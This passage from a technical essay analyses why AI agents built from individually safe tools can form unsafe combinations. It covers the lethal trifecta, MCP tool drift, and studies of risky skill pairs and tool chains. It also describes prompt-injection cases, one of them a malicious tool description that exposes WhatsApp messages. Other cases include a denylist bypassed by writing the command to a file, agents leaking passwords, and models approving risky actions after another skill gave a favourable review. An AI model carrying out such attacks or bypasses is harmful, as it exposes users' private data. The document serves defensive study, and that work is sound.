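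When two components rely on each other, the reasoning can be sound for safety properties, even though it looks circular, if each component meets its guarantee for as long as the other has met its own. Neither can be the first to violate its guarantee, because its contract rules out a violation while the other is still meeting its own. The same reasoning fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If two components are each guaranteed to send a message after receiving one, both guarantees hold even if neither ever sends a message.

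Contracts for the salary agent could use Denning's labels:

| Component | Relies on | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| File reader | The company has labelled its files correctly | Its output carries the file's label |
| Summariser | The labels on its inputs are correct | Its output carries every restriction on its inputs |
| Program that runs the agent | The labels on tool results are correct | Text it passes to a tool carries the labels of everything that went into it |
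| Email tool | The label on the text is correct | It sends the text only where the label allows |

The other components guarantee everything that the summariser, the agent's program and the email tool rely on. Only the labels on the original files depend on people.

Each guarantee can be checked on one trace at a time, so the ordinary composition theorems apply. Together the guarantees ensure that no text labelled as pay data reaches the distribution list, but recipients can still learn about pay through implicit flows and covert channels, which labels can miss. McLean doubted that any simple single-trace property could replace possibilistic confidentiality properties.

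### Would stronger isolation be enough?

Completely separating components can stop leaks that come from the connections between them. In McLean's model, a product of separate components preserves all four properties. Disconnecting the two counters would also stop their leak, because each would then hide its count with different messages.

But with complete separation, the salary agent could not produce its summary. Any weaker isolation has to let some text through, and the contracts are meant to control that text.

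Separation also requires more than blocking messages. In McLean's product, any trace of one component can occur alongside any trace of the other. The components that published *k* and *h* XOR *k* may never have communicated, but they used the same coin toss, so some pairs of traces were impossible. The programs that published 0 for an even secret and 1 for an odd one exchanged no messages, but they read the same secret and published to the same audience. Sandboxing each component would not have prevented either leak.

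One-way connections, delays and label checks allow more useful communication than complete separation. To choose among them, a designer must know in advance which components will exchange data and in which direction, but an agent determines this only at run time.

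## Software that chooses its own calls at run time

In an ordinary payroll program, a programmer decides where each function's output goes, and a reviewer can read that decision in the code. An agent's code is little more than a loop that runs whichever tool the language model selects, with whatever arguments the model generates.

An agent that chooses its own calls at run time is harder to review because nobody knows the order of calls in advance, every result goes into the same context, text the agent reads can change what it does next, and the tools change after approval.

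### A call graph that nobody wrote

A call graph shows which parts of a program call which others. For an agent, a reviewer can draw only the possible calls, with an arrow from the agent's loop to every tool. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them by itself, based on the context and the user's prompts. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to plan an international trip. The assistant works out the user's location and local time, finds the nearest international airport, looks up visa requirements, recommends flights and compiles an itinerary. The user specified none of these steps, and the same request might produce a different order next time.

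Suppose an agent has twenty tools, which form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. A team could review that many. But the agent can call tools in any order and repeat them, so there are 20⁵ = 3,200,000 possible sequences of five calls. A reviewer who spent one minute on each, eight hours a day, every day of the year, would need about eighteen years. A twenty-first tool would add 20 pairs and 884,101 sequences. These figures ignore the arguments passed to each call, so an email to the user and an email to a stranger count as the same call.

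Anthropic's directory lists over 950 MCP servers, which can form more than 450,000 pairs, and most servers offer several tools. Those tools may also make further calls that the agent can't see. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* examined 487 connectors, the third-party services that users can plug into Claude, and found that 189 appear to call a second AI service to fulfil a request. A complete log of the agent's own calls would not show what those connectors sent to the second service.

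### Checking the set of tools

A policy check does not have to list these sequences, because one run of the closure algorithm covers them all. But this also makes the check reject many sets of tools that would never have done any harm.

Suppose that five of the twenty tools read private data, four can send data outside the company, and eleven do neither. The policy forbids sending private data outside the company, and the list of rules treats a reader and a sender together as a possible leak, so the check refuses the full set. Yet in about 2.2 million of the 3.2 million possible five-call sequences, or 69 per cent, the agent never sends anything after reading private data. Many of the remaining sequences would send something unrelated, such as a lunch invitation. The check accepts only sets with no readers or no senders, about 9 per cent of the million or so possible sets. The largest accepted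 set has sixteen tools and cannot send anything outside the company.

These percentages treat all sequences as equally likely, whereas a well-made agent would presumably choose harmful ones much less often. But if an attacker can steer the agent, the average matters little, because the attacker needs only one sequence that works.

The check is least useful for an agent with a tool that can run any command on a computer. Such a tool can usually read files and send them out by itself, so the check rejects every set of tools that includes it.

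### One shared context

In an ordinary program, each value has its own variable, and a compiler can trace which variables contribute to which outputs. An agent's tool results usually go one after another into the model's context, the text the model reads before writing. Doshi and colleagues point out that each result can then influence all later reasoning.

A ten-step pipeline in which each step feeds only the next has nine connections to examine. When an agent makes ten calls, each call may depend on the result of any earlier one, which gives 45 possible connections. The model can reword what it has read, so a reviewer often cannot tell from the text which earlier results a call depends on.

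The choice of tool can also give information away. An agent that reads a medical report and then searches the web for oncologists reveals something about the report to the search engine, even if it copies none of the text. This is an implicit flow, like the one in Fenton's program.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), an MCP server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host, which is the application that runs the agent and manages its connections, keeps the full history. But it also combines what the servers return, and the model reads the combined results.

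The NSA warns that servers with no direct connection to each other can still receive information that the client shares freely, and that long-lived contexts can leak or blend across tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to check a payslip in the morning and answer a customer that afternoon, in the same conversation. Unless the host has removed the payslip, it is still in the context when the agent writes to the customer.

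### Text that chooses the next call

In most programs, the contents of a file can determine which function runs next only if a programmer wrote code for that case. SQL injection is an exception, in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Programmers treat it as a bug and can fix it by keeping commands and data separate.

Language models lack this separation, which makes prompt injection possible. The software developer Simon Willison coined that term by analogy with SQL injection. His *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) describes an attacker who emails somebody's assistant and asks it to forward the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox. As with Anthropic's browser agent, the sender gains authority through tools they have no permission to use.

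The text can also come from a tool's description, which every MCP server supplies so that the model knows when to use the tool. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages, although the two servers never communicated directly.

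Some agents keep notes between tasks, so planted text can also take effect long after the agent first reads it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and that one of the methods was this kind of "poisoned memory".

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's article, from June 2025, describes the best-known forbidden combination for agents. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three of these elements:

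- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally.

The first and third are abilities of the agent. The second describes its surroundings, and means that an attacker can get text in front of the model. An owner can remove an ability but may be unable to end the exposure, because anyone can email a person whose assistant reads their inbox. Written as a rule in Spera's model, the trifecta has three preconditions, and removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

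An agent that never sees outside text could still leak data by accident. In the salary case, reading and emailing were enough to leak the figures without an attacker.

The salary agent would still have the full trifecta if the company removed `send_email`. Willison points out that any tool able to make a web request can send out stolen data by including it in the request. The agent's `fetch_url` tool can therefore send data out as well as bring in untrusted content, and `read_file` gives the agent access to private data.

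A single component can contain all three elements. GitHub's MCP server could read private code, publish proposed changes, and read public issues, which are problem reports that outsiders can file. A reviewer could have found the whole combination by examining that server alone.

Other attacks need several components. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post by the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, describes one that combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a separate tool for running code. Because users routinely mix servers in this way, the post calls the risk "a property of the session, not of any single server".

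Willison lists seventeen cases of researchers finding this weakness in working products or features, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. A company can do this when it controls all the tools, but users who connect tools from several vendors have nobody to do it for them. Willison advises these users to avoid combining the three elements at all. The advice is sound, but it rules out useful software such as an assistant that reads and answers email, which has all three elements by design.

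### Tools that change after approval

Avoiding a combination also requires knowing what each tool can do, and that may change. The NSA notes that a server the user has already approved can often gain new abilities or access to more data without further approval.

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* measured how common such changes are. The company sells monitoring of these changes, so it benefits if customers worry about them. It tracked connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found changes in 931 of 2,517, or 37 per cent. Connectors that were already live gained 1,686 tools, and their developers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, which the model uses to decide when to call a tool. On 24 June, the security company Zscaler added 122 tools to one connector.

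The table shows four of the study's examples, with the number of pairs that each connector's own tools form.

| Connector | Tools at the start | Tools at the end | Pairs at the start | Pairs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 14 | 32 | 91 | 496 |
| Miro | 5 | 31 | 10 | 465 |
| Google Drive | 35 | 47 | 595 | 1,081 |
| Dropbox | 8 | 24 | 28 | 276 |

PromptArmor chose these connectors because their changes were notable, so they are not typical. The 37 per cent also includes connectors whose descriptions were merely reworded, and much of that rewording was probably harmless. Only 21 connectors, fewer than one in a hundred, went from read-only to being able to create, edit or delete content.

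The figures could also understate the problem. PromptArmor's separate counts of the two directories add up to 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June, so its total of 2,517 seems to include many that launched during the study and had less time to change. A new read-only tool can also complete a forbidden combination if the agent already has a way to send data.

During the same period, ChatGPT began to let connectors put instructions directly into the model's context, and 283 were doing so by the end of June. Instructions from one of them, Aleph, have the agent call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong, misleading or incomplete. PromptArmor warns that this feedback could contain sensitive data the user was working with. The instruction creates a new route for data that an earlier review could not have covered, even though a company might reasonably want feedback on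 its product.

A malicious developer can exploit the same gap between approval and use. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it, then replaced that description after the second use.

### What the July 2026 revision leaves to the host

MCP's maintainers released a major revision on 28 July 2026. Its main change, according to the Model Context Protocol's announcement (2026), was to make the protocol stateless. Previously, a client and a server opened a session, and the server could track what had happened in it. Now each request is self-contained, so any copy of the server can answer it. A server that needs to remember something between calls relies on handles that the model passes back.

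The announcement also describes tighter authorisation, tool lists that clients can cache, and headers that name the tool in each request. A company's gateway can use those headers to allow or block a call without reading its contents. But the announcement sets no rule about which tools an agent may use together. A gateway that checks only one tool name at a time would have allowed the salary agent's four calls.

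In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026), Nik Kale, who builds agent systems, argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. Kale writes that the session is no longer the unit of control, so companies have to inspect every call. This is a fair point about what one server could track, but each MCP client communicates with exactly one server, so the old sessions did not cover combinations of servers either. When the maintainers called risk a property of the session, they meant the user's whole session with the agent, which only the host can see.

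The Model Context Protocol therefore makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies, obtaining consent and controlling interactions between servers, but does not specify what the policies should be. The rules for tools recommend, but do not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview of the previous version, was stricter in tone, stating that hosts must obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool. However, this "must" was in lower case, and under the specification's own conventions the word is binding only in capitals. The overview also stated that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

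The new version makes tool lists slightly more predictable. A server's list may still change over time, but it must not differ between connections or change because of earlier requests on the same connection. If the server follows the rules, two users with the same rights should see the same tools at any given moment. Clients receive notices of changes only if they subscribe to them. Each list includes a hint about how long a stored copy stays fresh, which is five minutes in the Model Context Protocol's example. The rules for tools do not require the host to ask the user again when a new tool appears.

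According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the revision also marks for removal an option that let a server request context from all connected servers. Removing it closes one direct route between servers, although their results still end up together in the model's context.

Servers can attach hints to their tools, for example that a tool only reads or that it interacts with the outside world. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledge that such hints cannot establish how risky a tool is. The risk of a tool that searches email, for instance, depends on the other tools in the session, and an untrusted server can supply false hints. Companies including GitHub and OpenAI have proposed richer hints about trust and sensitivity. The protocol's interest group on annotations still lists as an open question how hints should relate to trust, security and human approval.

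### Harm from authorised calls

In the GitHub case, the agent made only calls that the user had authorised. The user had given the server blanket access, which the NSA describes as unrestricted reading and writing across private and public repositories. Text from an outsider with no access to the private repositories could then lead the agent to read private files and publish them.

Such harm can also happen without an attacker. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November that an AI coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find its configuration file. It then read all the computer's environment variables, the named settings in which developers often store passwords, and leaked live passwords. The article also describes leaks of production passwords and HR tokens after an assistant repeatedly read entire configuration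 files over ten sessions.

A program can usually read the environment variables of the account it runs under, so the assistant did not have to break any access rule. The leak is weaker evidence about composition than the salary example, because a code review rarely needs every setting on a computer and a narrower permission domain would probably have prevented it. Some details also come from the assistant's own description of what it did, and models can get such descriptions wrong.

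*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data-security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. It includes damage of any kind, so a single mistaken deletion counts as much as a harmful chain of calls. The cases show that such accidents happen in real companies, but not how often they happen or how many resulted from combinations of calls.

### What carries over from older systems

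Unix users may object that people have always combined programs at run time. Typing `cat salaries.csv | mail staff` sends the contents of a salary file to a mailing list, and the developers of `cat` and `mail` never reviewed the two together. Browsers and code editors run plug-ins from many companies, and plug-ins also change after review.

Much of the problem with agents also exists in ordinary software. Twenty shell commands form the same 190 pairs and 3.2 million five-call sequences as twenty tools, and the closure of a set of abilities does not depend on who chooses the calls. Doshi and colleagues connect the risks of agents to an older problem in software engineering, in which features that are safe on their own conflict when they run together.

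The main difference is who chooses the calls and what they know at the time. The person who types the shell command sees the source and the destination before anything runs, and may know that the salaries are confidential. The pipe passes the file to only one program. If the same person later writes to a customer, the shell will not add the salary figures to the message. `cat` also does not follow instructions in the files it prints, so an instruction to email the file to a stranger has no effect.

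Scripts run unattended, but a reviewer can read their commands beforehand. Plug-in systems are closer to agents because plug-ins from different companies can interact in ways nobody planned, but the plug-ins and their host program still normally follow code written in advance. An agent's model can choose a new sequence of calls for every task, based partly on text from strangers.

People can be misled too. A user might paste a malicious command from a web page into a shell, much as a model might follow an instruction in an email. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers also observe that a single injected instruction can make any agent with unrestricted shell access leak data, whether or not it uses MCP. In their view, the difference with MCP is that users can easily assemble a dangerous chain.

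A host could ask its user for approval before every call, which would put the user in roughly the shell user's position. But Doshi and colleagues note that people who see too many requests get used to them and grow tired of them, and MCP's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction. The requests also arrive one at a time. The shell user sees the salary file and the mailing list on the same line, while the agent's user may approve access to the file first and the email several steps later.

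## How often safe components form unsafe combinations

A company that gives its agent a file reader and an email tool has a forbidden combination on paper, but the agent may never leak anything. Studies of how common unsafe combinations are have counted three different things:

- candidates, which are sets of components whose abilities together match a forbidden combination
- real risks, which are the candidates left after someone checks that the components do have those abilities and could plausibly cause the harm
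- actions, which are harmful sequences of calls that an agent makes when it has the chance.

Published rates run from zero to more than 90 per cent, largely because the studies count different things and test different models.

### From phone apps to agent skills

Android researchers counted risky pairs of apps years before anyone did so for agents. In 2015, COVERT looked for permissions that leak from one app to another. In 2017, MR-Droid extended this kind of analysis to 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs. The approach is limited because the software has to infer each app's abilities, sometimes incorrectly, and finds only predefined kinds of danger.

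*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to agent skills and accepted the same limits. A skill is a bundle of instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs to extend what an agent can do. Android controls messages between apps based on what each app declares, but a language model decides whether to combine skills, so a count of risky pairs is a less reliable guide to what will happen than it is for apps.

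The researchers tried to download all 5,128 entries in ClawHub, a public registry of skills, and obtained 1,520. They later retried 286 of the failures and found 269 available, so most of those failures came from faults in their own software. They did not establish that the missing skills resemble the ones they analysed.

The SkillReact framework searches each skill's code and description for eight abilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting other programs. It then compares the results with ten forbidden combinations. A skill failed individual review if it contained a whole forbidden combination by itself, and 869 skills failed while 651 passed. Passing means only that the scanner found no complete combination, so a skill that passed could still be buggy or malicious.

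The 651 skills form 211,575 pairs. SkillReact flagged 47,075 of them, or 22.25 per cent, because the two skills together completed a forbidden combination. In 72 per cent of the flagged pairs, one skill could read files and the other could send data out.

### What survived a human check

The ability labels behind these figures are noisy. The scanner matches phrases as well as code, so a sentence such as "no API keys needed" can make a skill look as if it handles credentials. To test the labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabelled 50 of the skills. Agreement between the scanner and the model averaged 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.50 for sending data over the network but only 0.03 for reading files, and the most common flagged combination requires both labels.

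Wang and colleagues therefore had a person check a sample. One pair can match several forbidden combinations, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches. The researchers drew 20 matches for each combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged each one separately, and a human reviewer made the final decision. A match counted as real if both skills had the abilities in question and the harm was plausible.

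| Abilities in the forbidden combination | Pairs flagged | Upheld, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Read files, send data | 33,708 | 2 |
| Read environment variables, send data | 17,808 | 5 |
| Use credentials, send data | 13,568 | 5 |
| Use credentials, read files, send data | 6,996 | 5 |
| Read system information, send data | 2,968 | 3 |
| Read environment variables, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
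| Send data, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Use credentials, send data, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Accept network connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

The reviewer upheld 39 of the 200 hits. Weighted by how common each combination is, the upheld share is 18.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 11.3 to 27.4. The reviewer upheld a low share of hits for the most common combination, as expected given its unreliable file-reading label.

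Estimating the number of risky pairs from the number of hits requires assuming that the hits on any one pair are usually all real or all mistaken. Under that assumption, 18.2 per cent of the flagged pairs, or roughly 8,600, are real risks. They make up about 4 per cent of all pairs whose members had passed review. Without the assumption, the estimate shows only that at most 6.8 per cent of those pairs are risky, since each risky pair must account for at least one of the roughly 14,400 real hits.

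Even at a rate of 4 per cent, ten skills chosen at random from those that passed would contain nearly two risky pairs on average, because ten skills form 45 pairs. Users do not choose at random, however, and someone who installs ten skills that all draw charts may have no risky pairs.

The audit had only one reviewer, who saw both models' verdicts before deciding, and this weakens its findings. The reviewer upheld all 159 verdicts on which the models agreed, so human judgement changed the result only in the other 41 cases. Either the models were right every time they agreed or the reviewer deferred to them, and only a second reviewer who had not seen the models' verdicts could settle which.

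All these figures also assume a shared runtime, in which the agent can use every installed skill in one session without isolation between them. Wang and colleagues treat this as a worst case. Sandboxes, limits on network addresses and confirmation prompts would make some of the pairs harmless, but SkillReact does not measure how many.

The researchers also built a checker that runs whenever a user installs a skill. It combines the new skill's abilities with those already present, and warns the user or blocks the installation if this completes a forbidden combination that wasn't already present. The check takes less than a millisecond, but it relies on the same labels. It blocks any skill that completes the combination of using credentials and sending data, yet the reviewer upheld only a quarter of the sampled hits for that combination. If three out of four blocks are mistaken, users will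 probably learn to override them.

### Combinations confirmed by running the tools

Running tools gives better evidence of what they can do than reading their descriptions. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for three abilities that match the elements of the lethal trifecta: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. According to their descriptions, 5,666 tools had at least one of these abilities. When the researchers ran the tools, they confirmed only 1,062.

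Of the confirmed tools, 1,043 had exactly one of the three abilities and two had all three. A reviewer who checked each tool separately for the full trifecta would therefore reject only those two. But any set of three single-ability tools, one of each kind, also completes the trifecta, and there are about 33 million such sets (472 × 391 × 180). Nobody has run the tools in these sets together, so the sets are only candidates for unsafe combinations.

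In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) ran tools together. Their system, SCAN-MCP, covered 90,200 tools on 10,121 MCP servers collected in the spring and summer of 2025. It used Qwen3-Coder to match each tool to its code and Grok 4 Fast to look for vulnerabilities, including ways in which one tool's output or side effects could make another tool dangerous. A third model, gpt-oss-120b, did light consistency checks, and fixed rules discarded implausible proposals. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, 31 per cent of which involved a chain of tools. Most of these reports are unconfirmed, so the share of real vulnerabilities that involve chains may be different.

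The researchers then took a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by marketplace and programming language, and tried to reproduce every report on them in an isolated virtual machine. Nineteen of the 20 chains worked, and they came from nine servers. The researchers also ran the last tool of each chain by itself, from the same starting state, and it did not cause the harm in any of the 19 cases. This result, which a list of abilities cannot establish, is the most direct evidence so far that real tools can pass a test separately and fail it together.

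In one chain, a server's tool for running commands blocked those on a list of dangerous ones, but checked only the command's text. An analyst used a second tool to write a forbidden command into a file, then ran the file with the first tool, which allowed it. In another chain, a browser server opened an attacker's page, clicked its file-chooser button and uploaded a private file from the user's computer. The maintainers of a widely used browser server first considered a report of this chain out of scope, but changed how their software handles uploads about two weeks later.

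The sample almost certainly missed some chains. When Zha and colleagues switched off SCAN-MCP's filters, they confirmed eight more chains but also got 68 more reports that they could not confirm. They also left out chains that cross servers, which no server's developer is in a position to review. However, analysts made all the calls themselves, so the study does not show that any agent would have made them.

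*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, including OpenClaw, AutoGPT and LangChain, by having agents make the tool calls. Each application used GPT-5.1 as its model. The testing software first looked for tools whose inputs could reach a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database, then worked backwards to find other tools that could supply those inputs. For each chain, it revised a prompt until the agent completed the whole chain five times in a row. It then inserted malicious content and checked for the effect.

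Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of these needed more than one tool. The number of separate faults is probably smaller, because the applications contained only 199 tools with a reachable dangerous operation. Some of the vulnerabilities must therefore be different routes to the same tool, and repairing that tool might close all of them.

The malicious content came from the user in 225 of the 365 cases and from outside material, such as a web page, in the other 140. Malicious users matter to a company whose agent serves the public, but much less to someone who runs an agent on their own computer. The agents also needed a good deal of steering, completing the intended chain 27 per cent of the time with the first draft of a prompt and 95 per cent with the revised prompt. The study therefore shows that dangerous chains can run in almost all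 of these applications, but not how often they run in ordinary use.

### Dependencies that are not dangers

*Safety is Non-Compositional* reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 trajectories (95 per cent interval 39.4 to 45.8) contain conjunctive dependencies, which are steps that need two or more other things first. A trajectory is a record of the tool calls in one task, and these came from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench. The figure measures how common such dependencies are, not how often combinations are unsafe.

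Such steps are usually harmless. For example, Spera's travel system can issue an itinerary only after booking both a flight and a hotel. A trajectory did not have to reach a forbidden outcome to be counted, so one that ended in a good itinerary would be part of the 42.6 per cent.

More than two-fifths of these tasks contain joint preconditions, which supports Spera's choice of a model that allows them. But the figure puts no upper or lower limit on the rate of unsafe combinations, because joint dependencies can be harmless and some harmful combinations involve none.

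### What models did with risky skills

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would act on the combinations that SkillReact had flagged. They put the text of two skills in a model's instructions and explicitly asked it to fetch a program from the internet and run it. They gave each model this request nine times, using three different pairs of skills.

Three models had working tools, and the researchers recorded the commands each one issued. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied fully in all nine trials, Claude Opus 4.7 did the first half of the task in eight and refused in the ninth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. Six other models could only answer in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed in all nine trials, Qwen3.6-Flash in eight and GLM-5.1 in three. Qwen3.7-Max agreed fully once and partly once.

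To test whether the skills had caused any of this, the researchers gave the six text-only models the same request with different skills installed, three times each.

| Skills installed | Complied, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| First skill of the risky pair | 12 |
| Second skill of the risky pair | 11 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 |
| The risky pair | 11 |

The models complied most often when they had no skills, and they complied no more often with the risky pair than with an unrelated pair. So the trials measured how willing each model was to obey an openly harmful request, not any effect of combining the skills.

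Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine which harms are reachable, while the model determines whether to pursue them. That distinction is sound, but their trials test only the model's role. The Claude models already had a tool that could run any command, so the pair of skills gave them no new ability. The other six models had no working tools, so no harm was reachable with or without the skills.

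It is unclear why any skill at all lowered compliance. One possible reason, proposed in *Instruction Bleed* (2026), is that models process their whole context together and a block of text can affect unrelated tasks. In that paper's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored CV matches 0.17 higher on average (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.31) when an agent's instructions included one irrelevant block. The task and model were different, so this is only weak evidence.

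*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) paired a skill that can only look things up with one that can make changes, in 150 simulated cases. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent changed the particular target that the first skill had found. Across nine models, the average rate of harmful trials was 0 per cent with only the first skill and 1.4 per cent with only the second. It rose to 33.6 per cent when the agent had both skills and an ordinary request that did not tell it to chain them.

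The scoring partly explains the low figures for single skills, since an agent without the first skill had no target to find, but it does not explain the differences between models. In a second test, five of the models had to decide whether to install a harmful skill. They chose to install it in 1.1 per cent of trials on average when they received the request alone, and in 83.9 per cent when another skill had first given a favourable security review.

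| Model | Harmful change with both skills (%) | Harmful installation after a favourable review (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5 | not tested |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0 | 97.8 |
| GLM-5 | 26.4 | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4 | 96.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 100 |

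Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result in the first test but tied for the worst in the second, so a model that resists one kind of combination may be highly vulnerable to another.

In a third test, ten models decided whether to approve risky requests in areas such as finance and personnel. They approved 15.7 per cent after reading unrelated material and 34.0 per cent after another skill had given an opinion but not authorisation. Kimi-K2's approval rate rose from 47.3 to 88.4 per cent, while GPT-5.4's fell from 9.5 to 7.3 per cent.

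All these rates come from cases that researchers built to provoke failures. The 82 tasks that Jiang and colleagues used were also built for that purpose, and they say the tasks do not represent ordinary business traffic. Attacks on those tasks succeeded 25 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

### Risk beyond the sum of the parts

To say that a combination is riskier than its parts, we need to subtract what the parts contribute separately. Let r(AB) be the rate of harm with components A and B both present, r(A) and r(B) the rates with only one of them, and r(∅) the rate with neither. The usual measure of interaction is

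r(AB) − r(A) − r(B) + r(∅).

For the first test by Xie and colleagues, this gives 33.6 − 0 − 1.4 + 0 = 32.2 percentage points, so almost all the risk came from having both skills.

The measure can mislead on its own. In the SkillReact control, the pair of skills was less risky than having no skills, yet the measure gives 11/18 − 12/18 − 11/18 + 17/18 = 5/18, or about 28 points. The result is positive only because the skills reduced compliance by five and six trials out of 18 when used separately, but by six instead of eleven when used together. An interaction is a concern when the combined rate is also high compared with the rates for the parts.

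CCL-Bench, the evaluation method in *Unsafe Only in Combination*, makes such comparisons systematically. It turns existing agent security tests into matched versions so that researchers can estimate how much risk comes from having several elements at once. One interaction it estimates is among the three elements of the lethal trifecta.

The same paper proposes a defence, CAPSPLIT-IB, which represents each unsafe combination as a weighted link between several abilities, much like the rules in Spera's model. When the agent proposes an unsafe call, the defence looks for the smallest change that makes the call acceptable. Across three test sets, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, it cut the share of successful attacks from 27.03 to 1.18 per cent. These tests consist of deliberate attacks, so 27.03 per cent is not a rate for everyday use either.

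### Can refusal replace a structural check?

A structural check, such as SkillReact's, looks at which abilities are present together. It might seem unnecessary if a model reliably refused to do harm. Refusal can stop a combination that nobody thought to list, does not depend on noisy labels, and does not block the many flagged pairs that would never cause trouble. In one early batch of SkillReact trials, all 27 attempts to steer Claude models with hidden instructions failed.

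But refusals vary with how a request reaches the model. In that batch, which only outlined the skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most compliant of the three models tested, attempting a forbidden action in 10 of 27 trials. When Wang and colleagues supplied the text of real skills, it did so in none of 80. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed in the opposite direction, from 4 of 27 trials to all 39 trials of the direct request. The two sets of trials used different mixtures of requests, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the first set's results were a poor guide to the second's.

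Attackers can exploit this variation. Wu and colleagues tried the plain malicious input five times on each of 100 vulnerabilities they had confirmed. It worked in 18 per cent of trials. Five altered versions of the input, with the same prompt and tools, worked in 89 per cent. The researchers had already used such alterations to confirm these vulnerabilities, so a fresh sample would give a lower figure. Still, many of the plain input's failures must have depended on what the input looked like, since the tools could do the same damage in every trial.

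Owners also change models, sometimes just to save money. If the model's refusals are the only safeguard, an agent that refused every harmful request can start obeying every one as soon as its owner switches models, even if its tools and permissions stay the same.

Refusal also requires something that the model can recognise as harmful. SkillReact's request was openly suspicious, so a model could refuse it without knowing which skills were installed. But the user of the salary agent asked for an executive summary. To refuse, the model would have had to know where the figures in its paragraph came from and who was on the list, and notice that it was about to send those people figures they were not allowed to see.

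## Rules that cover a whole chain of calls

To refuse the salary email, the model would have needed information about where the figures in it came from and who was entitled to see them. Software outside the model can track this information and enforce rules based on it. The simplest rule is enforced before the agent starts and doesn't depend on what the agent will read.

### Removing one element in advance

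An owner who has a complete list of forbidden combinations can deny the agent at least one ability from each. Even a long list may require few removals. The agent with two tools for each of 20 stages had more than a million forbidden combinations, but removing both tools for any one stage prevents all of them. Finding the smallest set of removals is NP-hard in general, although owners usually care more about which abilities a task can do without. SkillReact's checker applies the same principle whenever a user installs a skill.

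Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the principle into a guideline against prompt injection. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these properties within a session, unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check on it. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C is broader than his third element because it includes actions such as deleting files. The rule therefore covers damage as well as theft.

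Giving up any one property makes an agent less useful. Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox, summarises new messages and replies to them. Without A, it can read only messages from trusted senders. Without B, it must work in something like a test environment with no real data. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or must wait for a person to check each draft. Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background tasks where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

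The salary agent has all three properties, because `fetch_url` brings in text from the web. If the company took its benchmarks from a trusted internal database instead, the agent would have only B and C and would comply with the rule, but it would still email the salaries to the distribution list. Meta warns that the rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' own mistakes. To prevent this leak, the company would have to remove either the file reader or the email tool, but the agent needs both to do its job.

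### Letting past reads limit later actions

A rule that depends on what has already happened can leave the agent with more of its abilities. In 1989, Brewer and Nash proposed such a rule, the Chinese Wall policy, for consultants who advise competing companies. It sorts companies into conflict-of-interest classes and lets each consultant see information about at most one company in each class. Young's *The Chinese Wall Policy* gives the example of a lawyer who advises American Airlines. She may not also advise United Airlines, but she may advise McDonald's. Before she took an airline as a client, she could have chosen either one.

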